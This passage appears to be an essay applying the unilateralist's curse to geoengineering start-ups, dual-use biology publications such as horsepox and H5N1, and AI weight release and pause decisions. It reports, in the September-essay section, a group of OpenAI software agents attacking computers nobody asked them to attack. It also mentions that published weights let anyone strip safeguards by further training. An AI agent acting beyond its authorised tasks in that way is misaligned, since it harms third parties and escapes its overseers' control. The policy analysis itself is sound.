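Two private companies have taken very different approaches to solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, launches weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and sells "Cooling Credits" online. It was doing so in 2025 under the slogan "Make Earth Cool Again", according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Kloosterman reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (December 2026) that the company had 13 months of cash left.

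Stardust Solutions has much more money, having raised $75 million from private investors, but as of September 2026 it had done only laboratory tests, according to La Capital. Three Israeli physicists founded the company in 2023. Two of them had worked for the Israeli government as nuclear physicists, but the company says it has no affiliation with that government. It is based near Tel Aviv and registered in the US state of Delaware. It hopes to sell governments its particles and the systems for spreading and monitoring them.

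The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię*, describes Stardust's two types of particle, which are silica, a common food additive, and calcium carbonate coated with silica. The company's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, claims that a million tonnes would cool the planet by about half a degree and cost about $10 billion, and that the company would have to repeat this every year. Stardust has published six technical papers, which were still awaiting peer review in September 2026. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, says the company greatly exaggerates how confident anyone can be that its particles are safer than sulphur.

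At that price, the $75 million Stardust has raised would pay for less than three days of cooling. Make Sunsets' balloons can't carry anything close to a million tonnes. Neither company can set the earth's temperature, so their existence doesn't refute Horton's argument, which is about programmes large enough to do so.

Stardust could still make the free-driver problem worse. If it sells a tested system, governments won't have to develop their own, so more of them could act. The most eager customer would then set the amount of cooling. Unlike the disinterested actors in the 2016 model, the company also has a financial interest in finding a customer. Pierrehumbert objects that investors' appetite for profit shouldn't decide whether anyone interferes with the atmosphere. Yedvab told Politico that his investors were backing the idea that the world needs "a safe and responsible and controlled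 option for sunlight reflection".

Neither company could have asked an international authority for approval. According to *The Dark Sun Network*, an article in the University of Colorado Law Review, no global framework guides the development or use of the technology. The article recommends building one from the bottom up, starting with American environmental law, and argues that the framework must not let some countries dominate others.

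Governments have mostly confined themselves to research and warnings, which don't settle who may release sunlight-reflecting particles, or how much. The British research agency ARIA committed £57 million in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita. According to Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*, Switzerland tried and failed to get the United Nations to regulate geoengineering and study its risks. Green also describes a UN Environment Programme working paper that treats reflecting sunlight as a last resort and says current science doesn't support it as a viable response to climate change.

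University researchers have faced opposition too. In 2021, protests ended a Harvard plan to test calcium carbonate in the stratosphere. In 2025, a University of Washington team's secret plans to test cloud brightening over 10,000 square kilometres caused an international outcry when they became public. A small test might do little physical harm, but people who oppose geoengineering altogether may still object, because a successful test would bring large-scale use closer.

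In October 2026, a philanthropic organisation brought more than 250 scientists, campaigners and funders together behind closed doors in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). As at the 1975 Asilomar conference, a private group of experts was discussing risks to everyone. But while the biologists at Asilomar broadly agreed on their aim, the geoengineering field is still deeply divided over money, governance and whether to use the technology at all. A few years before the Reykjavik meeting, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for it.

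## Publishing dangerous biology

A laboratory can release a dangerous result by publishing it once, whereas a country trying to cool the planet has to keep acting. After publication, nobody can take the information back, even if every other laboratory with the same result kept it secret. Publication therefore fits the basic model of the curse better than geoengineering does.

The hard cases come from *dual-use research*, whose results could be used for both good and harm. A virologist who publishes and one who refuses usually both want fewer people to die of disease, so when they disagree, one of them has probably misjudged the risk. But scientists' errors may be skewed toward publishing. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists withhold, and that funders increasingly require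 scientists to make their data public. Because these pressures affect many scientists, harmful disclosures may be more likely than the model's figures suggest.

### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone could use the published finding to make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

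The Australian government judged that publishing was safer. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues, its main worry was that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some critics thought the paper only endangered society. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Other experts welcomed the paper because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

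Stories also circulated about researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially dangerous result and published nothing. If the stories are true, some scientists faced a similar choice and held back, but left no record for others to learn from. A scientist who finds nothing in the journals can't tell whether colleagues made the same discovery and kept quiet or never made it.

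### H5N1 influenza

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. By 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in the United States and Japan, had each made a form of it that could spread between mammals. They used different methods, and either scientist alone could have revealed that this was possible. Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta that September, before any outside body had given an opinion on publication.

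The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December that the journals leave out key details. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what happened next. Both scientists initially agreed to the omissions, but in February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) panel of virologists and one bioethicist recommended publishing everything. The US board met again in March and changed its advice to match. Dutch export rules held up Fouchier's paper until he obtained a licence, but both papers appeared that year.

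The board's original advice was also hard to carry out. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board, explain in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that under a 1985 US directive the government either classifies fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish it. The directive did not allow for a partly secret paper, and classifying work that scientists had already done in the open was impractical.

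Two governments, the WHO and the journals had all taken part, so the decision was not left to one reckless scientist. But the advice depended on which group gave it. Virologists, who dominated the WHO panel, knew most about how the research could help track dangerous flu strains, but they also had a professional interest in keeping their field open. Nobody separately represented the people who would suffer in a pandemic.

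Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to suspend experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Douglas (2014) notes in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that any of them could have broken the agreement. The underlying dispute remained unsettled. After further experiments and safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government imposed its own pause in 2014 and lifted it in December 2017.

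### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013, a research team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The team asked to publish its two papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote was available.

Without the sequence, other scientists could not check the claim or begin work on an antidote. When other laboratories eventually obtained strains of the bacterium that produces the toxin, they found that existing antitoxins worked against it, so the danger was much smaller than the original papers had suggested.

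This resembles a spoiler case, because checking the claim required the cooperation of the team that held the data. In the model, people's errors are fixed, but here secrecy helped an error survive, because the team and the journal overestimated the danger and so restricted the information that would have corrected them. Lewis, Millett and colleagues quote a commentary on the later findings that called it unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. People who withhold results, like those who publish them, can have interests of their own.

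Imperiale and Casadevall consider the decision to withhold the sequence responsible given what people believed at the time, though it would also have delayed an antidote if the threat had been real. The journal could at least release the sequence later, but it could not have undone publication if the toxin really was untreatable.

### Horsepox

In 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since smallpox was eradicated, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held live samples. Few people now have any immunity. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans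 accept that any method for making horsepox could also be used to make smallpox.

Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), an approved vaccine could earn the company a voucher for faster government review of a drug. Companies can sell these vouchers, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars.

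Evans and his colleagues obtained the approvals their university required, and lawyers reviewed the relevant legislation. Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Evans had also served since 2001 on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded, when he announced it in an unscheduled presentation in November 2016. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act". Evans says that the WHO knew of his plans, because he had told another of its groups in 2015 that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus.

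The team may not have needed to make the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample, and Evans had asked about it in 2014. He told NPR that the agency would have supplied it for research, but he feared that some forgotten restriction on the sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known a natural one was available. Better communication between the two partners might have prevented the experiment.

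A couple of journals turned the paper down, and at least one of them raised biosecurity concerns. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after its dual-use research committee of about seven members discussed it by email for a couple of weeks. The committee did not consult outside security experts. Its chair, the pox virologist Grant McFadden, knew Evans well and thought the work only built on published methods. Several outsiders wrote to the journal to object, and one asked it to hold back some details to allow time for wider discussion. A committee member saw the letters only a few days before publication and said they would probably not have changed his opinion of the research. The paper appeared in January 2018.

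### Whether horsepox was a case of the curse

A month later, Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse. In an argument that Lentzos (2018) quotes in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, Lewis imagines 100 scientists who each consider, impartially and in good faith, whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. With that many actors in the basic model, even an initiative worth −2 goes ahead 90% of the time.

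There is good evidence that the horsepox team overestimated the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argues that the promised vaccine depended on four assumptions: that modern smallpox vaccines were descended from horsepox, that horsepox was safer than those vaccines, that existing vaccines were not safe enough, and that there was demand for a new one. Koblentz doubts all four. Newer vaccines already avoided the heart problems that worried Tonix, and the US government, the only customer large enough, had said it was not interested in funding new types. Even if the assumptions were independent and each 70% likely, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. Evans himself told NPR that he "could argue either side of the equation" on the vaccine's usefulness.

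It is less clear that other scientists had considered the experiment and rejected it. The 100 scientists are imaginary, and real pox researchers may have held back because they lacked a sponsor or had no use for the virus. Experts disagree about how many people could have done the work. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the published protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out. If the second view is right, publication increased the number of people who could make the next and more dangerous decision.

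Money also complicates the case. Evans, a consultant for Tonix, says he would not profit personally from a vaccine, but the company stood to gain a great deal. The horsepox case therefore clearly shows how one group can act before others have a say, but it is a less certain example of people making an honest mistake about the common good.

Noyce and Evans defend the work by arguing that talented scientists could have worked out the method from earlier publications, while people without advanced training and equipment could not use it even now. They expect synthetic viruses to help in developing vaccines and cancer treatments. They also think governments should control dangerous pathogens rather than new technology, as Canada does by making it a crime to possess smallpox, because attempts to oppose new technology have always failed.

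DiEuliis and colleagues likewise thought the experiment demonstrated abilities that experts already assumed scientists had. One of Evans's reasons for doing it, he told the WHO committee, was to show that recreating a pox virus was more than a theoretical possibility. That reason is weaker if experts already believed this. Endy disputes that the paper contained little new, and says it included things he would not have known how to do.

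### National approval and global risk

Inglesby, who had written to the journal to oppose publication, objects in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that the approvals covered the wrong risk. The university's biosafety officers and the Canadian safety standard dealt mainly with accidents that might infect laboratory workers or the surrounding community. The greatest danger came from the information in the horsepox paper, which could help someone cause an outbreak anywhere in the world. Evans himself believed that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of regulating some of the steps involved.

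A more thorough Canadian review would have made a mistake less likely, but Canadian officials would still have been accepting a risk on behalf of people in every other country, who had no vote in Canada and no way to appeal. The WHO committee had a better claim to represent those people, though it too was a small group of experts.

American rules would not have done much better. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues conclude in *Policy Case Study* that US biosecurity policies, read strictly, would not have applied because horsepox was not on the official list of dangerous agents. Safety rules would probably have led to some review, but not because of the danger from the published information. Lentzos adds that the dual-use policies covered only government-funded research and left most decisions to individual researchers.

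Suppose that 20 laboratories can each publish a result worth −1. If they are all naive actors, at least one publishes 97% of the time. If each also needs permission from its own national board, and the boards make independent errors as often as the scientists do, the chance falls to 40%. If all 20 instead need permission from the same international board, it falls to 15%. But the international board would also block 16% of beneficial results, while the separate boards would almost never stop every laboratory from publishing one. The boards provide this protection only if they consider the danger of publishing the result, not just whether a virus might escape.

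The synthesis of horsepox led the US government and DNA manufacturers to consider how to better screen orders for dangerous sequences, but it did less to change what scientists and the public expected. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and Koblentz (2020) writes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that nobody seemed to notice.

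### What journals can do

In February 2003, after the mousepox paper and the anthrax letters of 2001, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals issued a joint statement on publication and security. They insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also accepted that an editor might occasionally find that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, and that the journal should then change the paper or not publish it.

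The statement left each journal to make its own decision. As Inglesby points out about horsepox, several journals may reject a dangerous paper, but only one needs to accept it. If each journal judges independently and wrongly accepts such a paper 20% of the time, authors willing to try five journals will succeed 67% of the time, and those willing to try ten will succeed 89% of the time. A shared adviser would reduce the risk. Imperiale and Casadevall wanted a national board to help editors, but none existed in 2018. They also warned that authors could bypass journals by posting papers online before peer review.

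Editors have rarely used their power to withhold research. Imperiale and Casadevall report that journals faced with worrying papers on enhanced viruses almost always published them in full, often asking for more detail about safety measures. By the time an editor decides whether to publish a paper, the scientists have done the work, and reviewers and colleagues know about it. Refusing to publish the paper may also draw attention to its contents.

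### Deciding before the experiment

Inglesby therefore wants scientists to assess the danger before they begin, as do Lewis, Millett and colleagues. At that stage, reviewers can find a safer way to reach the same goal, such as using the CDC's sample of horsepox, and there are no results to leak. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggests that researchers in a few fields should register planned experiments and have other scientists review them. He proposes starting with gene drives and synthetic viruses that infect mammals, because individuals could release either without anyone else's agreement.

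But scientists can't always predict what an experiment will reveal. The US definition of worrying dual-use research covers work that people can "reasonably" expect to be open to serious misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall, who served on the board that wrote the definition, came to think that most scientists and editors could not make this judgement. They propose asking first whether the scientific question is important enough to justify the risk. If Koblentz is right about the vaccine, the horsepox work would probably have been hard to justify under this test.

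Lentzos would go further and require scientists, funders and publishers to prove that research is safe. She objects to weighing risks against benefits because people know too little about either. But almost no biological research could meet a strict version of her standard. If any reviewer could stop an experiment by pointing to a danger that nobody had ruled out, the most pessimistic reviewer would decide whether it went ahead, as in a spoiler case.

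### Sharing information with defenders

Disclosure can be partial. Lewis, Millett and colleagues recommend releasing information in whatever way most favors people trying to prevent harm over people trying to cause it. The right choice depends partly on who might misuse the result. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, they probably already know anything that is easy to discover, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy discovery may be worth keeping secret, because most of them would not make it themselves.

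Lewis, Millett and colleagues think that at least limited disclosure may have been better than secrecy for toxin H, because other scientists could have assessed the danger sooner. They would require a stronger case for publishing the mousepox result, since a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. H5N1 is more difficult because full publication helps people who might misuse the virus, while secrecy makes it harder for health agencies to watch for dangerous strains in nature. One compromise is to check the identity of anyone who asks for sensitive details, though this conflicts with US policy, under which research is either classified or open.

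Warnings can also be dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues write that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Esvelt makes a similar point about media coverage that spelled out the implications of horsepox research. People who oppose a publication can therefore be in a unilateralist situation themselves, since a single protest can alert everyone to the danger.

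### Whether scientists can leave the judgement to others

Early review and careful disclosure both require somebody to think about how others will use the research. Douglas, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the curse, uses the term *scientific isolationism* for the view that scientists can leave this to other people. In its strongest form, the view is that nobody deciding about research has to consider how others are likely to use the results. Douglas finds this implausible, since most people expect a company selling weapons or chemicals to consider what its customers might do with them. Knowledge may be valuable for its own sake, but that value need not outweigh every possible harm.

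A weaker version exempts only individual scientists and research groups. One argument for it is that restraint is pointless because someone else will soon make the same discovery. Douglas replies that the flu researchers' pause delayed their field by up to a year, which could be long enough for governments to prepare new rules or defences. He also suggests that scientists may have reason not to join a group that causes harm, even if their own contribution makes little difference.

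Douglas thinks a better argument is that society could divide the moral work. A defence lawyer can argue for one client and leave the court to see that the verdict is fair. Similarly, scientists could concentrate on research while specialised agencies judged its dangers. The agencies would have more relevant expertise, and scientists would not have to repeat the agencies' assessments.

The arrangement works only if the agencies assess the risk of misuse. Douglas wrote in 2014 that ethics committees usually considered how scientists carried out their research, not how others might misuse the results, and that most funders did not consider misuse either. The horsepox team later consulted many officials, but Inglesby could find no public account of how they had weighed the risks. Even with better agencies, Douglas would expect scientists to assess the risk at least briefly when the danger is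 clear and severe. The dual-use problem normally arises in those cases, so isolationism does not let scientists avoid it.

His conclusion is compatible with the principle of conformity, because a scientist has to notice that an experiment is dangerous before referring it to a group.

### Mirror life and American policy

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. They feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts to create them. They did not oppose research on mirror-image molecules for use in medicine.

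Some of the 38 had been interested in creating mirror cells. They thought this was at least a decade away, so they could discuss the danger before anyone had a finished organism or a paper to defend. In June 2025, scientists continued the discussion at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. But nobody had appointed the 38 to speak for humanity, and their request was not binding. The same was true of the biologists who called for a pause before the Asilomar conference. The 38 also had to explain the danger publicly to prevent it, which is less risky while nobody can build the organisms.

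The US government has relied more on its control of funding. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous *gain-of-function research*, which gives microbes new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The order ended federal funding for such work in countries with inadequate oversight and suspended it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. The White House had 120 days to replace the existing rules but missed the September 2025 deadline.

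The order's definition includes recreating extinct pathogens, so it comes closer to covering horsepox than the older list of dangerous agents did. But the suspension applied only to federal money, and a private company had paid for the horsepox experiment in Canada. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked the power to act. Even a successful American law would leave laboratories in other countries free to decide for themselves.

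## Releasing, withholding and pausing AI

An AI company that has trained a new model can keep it private, sell access to it, or publish its *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does. A company that sells access runs the model on its own computers, so it can block dangerous requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards with further training and pass on copies. As with the horsepox paper, one developer can decide to publish alone, and nobody can undo the decision.

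A joint pause has the opposite structure. If five companies agree to stop training more powerful models, any one of them can end the pause by continuing to train them. A veto usually prevents action, but a company that vetoes a pause keeps building. Requiring everyone's agreement therefore doesn't offset the curse here, because the developer most willing to go ahead still decides for the others.

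| Decision | Who can bring it about | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Any one developer, or a thief | No |
| Selling access to a model | Any one developer | Yes, except for harm that users have already done |
| Training a more powerful model | Any one developer with enough money and computers | Only while the developer keeps the weights secure |
| Pausing together | All the leading developers | Yes, and any one of them can |

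### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, withheld the full version of its new language model, GPT-2. The model could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

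This *staged release* depended on other people's restraint as well as OpenAI's. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy of the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, reasoning that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy, arguing that many others could easily do the same. Leahy had acted as the principle of conformity recommends, but his restraint delayed a public copy by less than two months.

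GPT-2 proved fairly harmless. Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, calls it "quaint" in hindsight and mentions it while doubting a later warning from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. As with recombinant DNA, a harmless outcome doesn't show that caution was unreasonable, and here caution delayed the full release by only nine months. But Reece's reaction suggests that people may be slower to believe the next warning, a drawback that the model of the curse leaves out.

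### Open and restricted models

A developer can also give the weights to selected people, but any one of those people can then publish the weights. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

In July 2026, supporters of open models published a letter that described such models as part of a long tradition of learning from and improving existing technology. According to the programmer Willison, Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

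Many open models have been useful to researchers and small companies. Such benefits can outweigh the curse if enough releases are good. In the comparison between five naive actors and a single decider, about 96% of releases have to be good if harmful ones are irreversible and do ten times as much harm as good ones do good. A long run of harmless releases is weak evidence that a model will be harmless if it can do things its predecessors couldn't.

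According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was also delaying the general release of some newer models until it had better *classifiers*, programs that detect misuse. Holding back a model protects the public only until another developer releases a comparable one, but the company can later reverse the decision.

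### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Many people who consider AI dangerous build it anyway, because they expect others to build it less carefully. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The 2016 model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, so an actor can ignore every case in which someone else would act anyway. This assumption rules out the argument that a careful company should build a system before its less careful rivals do. If the company would build it more safely, the cases in which a rival would otherwise build it matter, because going first leads to a less bad outcome.

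Suppose a system would do 6 units of harm if a careful company built it and 10 if a rival did, and only the first such system matters. If the company holds back, the expected harm is 10 times the chance that a rival builds the system, so building is better when that chance is above 60%. At 80%, building reduces the expected harm from 8 to 6, but at 50% it raises the harm from 5 to 6. If the company were only slightly safer than its rivals, so that its own system would do 9 units of harm, it would have to be more than 90% sure that a rival would go ahead for building to be better.

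The argument therefore defeats the case for restraint when a much more reckless rival is close behind and will go ahead regardless, because the careful company can't prevent the harm by stopping.

The case for building is much weaker if the rival builds its own system as well. If the rival is certain to build and both systems do harm, the careful company's system adds 6 units of harm to the rival's 10. To justify building, the company has to make the rival's system safer, reducing its harm from 10 units to less than 4. Amodei claims an effect of this kind, which he calls a "race to the top". In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic also encourages others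 to race. Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

The argument that rivals will build a system anyway becomes a form of the curse when the rivals reason in the same way. Suppose five companies would each prefer that nobody built the system, but each expects the others to go ahead. All five build it, and each can point to the other four as proof that its prediction was right, although the prediction came true only because everyone acted on it. A company therefore needs to ask whether its rivals would still build the system if they could see that it had stopped.

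Companies also have to judge how careful they are. Suppose that none of the five is safe enough to justify going first, but each gets this wrong as often as an actor in the basic model misjudges an initiative worth −1. At least one of them then wrongly decides to lead 58% of the time, and the company that overrates itself most is the most likely to. The industry's history fits this pattern, with each new company adding a competitor without replacing one. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI while criticising it.

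A company shouldn't necessarily build a system now just because someone else is certain to build it eventually. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

### Profits and shared beliefs

The actors in the 2016 model care only about the common good, but AI companies also make money from the models they release. Suppose an initiative worth −1 to the world gives the company that carries it out a private gain of 0.5. The company goes ahead whenever its estimate of the initiative's value to the world is above −0.5, which happens 31% of the time, compared with 16% without the private gain. With five such companies, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%.

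Commercial motives can also favour calls for restraint. Reece remarks that a pause is convenient for a company that already has billions of dollars coming in. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company's eagerness or caution is therefore not a reliable sign of what its leaders think would be best for everyone.

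The companies' errors are also strongly correlated, because their researchers read the same papers, use similar methods and move between the same few employers. As in the basic model, this correlation weakens the curse but makes it more likely that all the companies are wrong at once. People who think nobody should build advanced AI rarely apply for jobs building it, so a vote among developers would leave many of them out, just as a vote among countries able to cool the planet would leave out many opponents of doing so.

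### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to stop if its safety work fell behind. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The May 2025 version still committed the company to not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A promise like this works against the curse because the company sets the conditions for stopping before it has a new model it is eager to use.

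Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

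Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a strong argument that they have contained that risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, when a company is under the most pressure to neglect safety.

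Anthropic's second reason for the change is what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk of them helping someone make a weapon is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies have also been inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Anthropic has added safeguards when it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act.

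This uncertainty makes the curse worse, because a bad decision is more likely when errors are large compared with the possible harm. It also undermines any promise to stop at a set level of danger, because a company may not be able to tell whether it has reached that level.

### Pausing together

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause in which "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" would have to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The *frontier* means the most capable models that exist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company's reason is that a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

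If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping such an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. With ten companies, it is 35%. Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

A company can still slow AI down on its own if it is in the lead and the pause is short. Suppose it is three months ahead of its closest rival, which continues at the same speed. If it pauses for six weeks, nobody moves the frontier forward in that time. If it pauses for a year, the rival overtakes it after three months, and the other nine months have no effect on the frontier. The argument that rivals will race ahead anyway is therefore a good reason not to stop indefinitely, but a poor reason to refuse every delay.

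On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and others signed later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei and other senior figures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

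Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all stopped. Sharing estimates of the danger doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't arise from anyone misjudging the danger. The companies would need an agreement to stop, with penalties for any company that broke it.

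But some of the companies may be in an easier position, because a company that would stop if it knew the others had stopped mainly needs a way to check on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in September that the company was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

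### The September essay and the White House accord

Amodei proposed such a check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He had since come to believe that the industry should slow down, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and a group of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

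His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

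Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported the proposal but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld some new abilities from the public. His version would reduce the danger from customers but not from systems that companies use internally. thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

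Governments were less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Neither objection was mainly about whether the technology was safe. A worldwide pause would need both governments to agree, so either could block it.

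On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. If the companies follow it, a cautious one won't have to adopt such measures before its rivals do, and outside evaluators may catch mistakes that insiders miss. But each company still decides for itself when to go ahead, so the accord does little to stop the most optimistic one.

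### Delays since October

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

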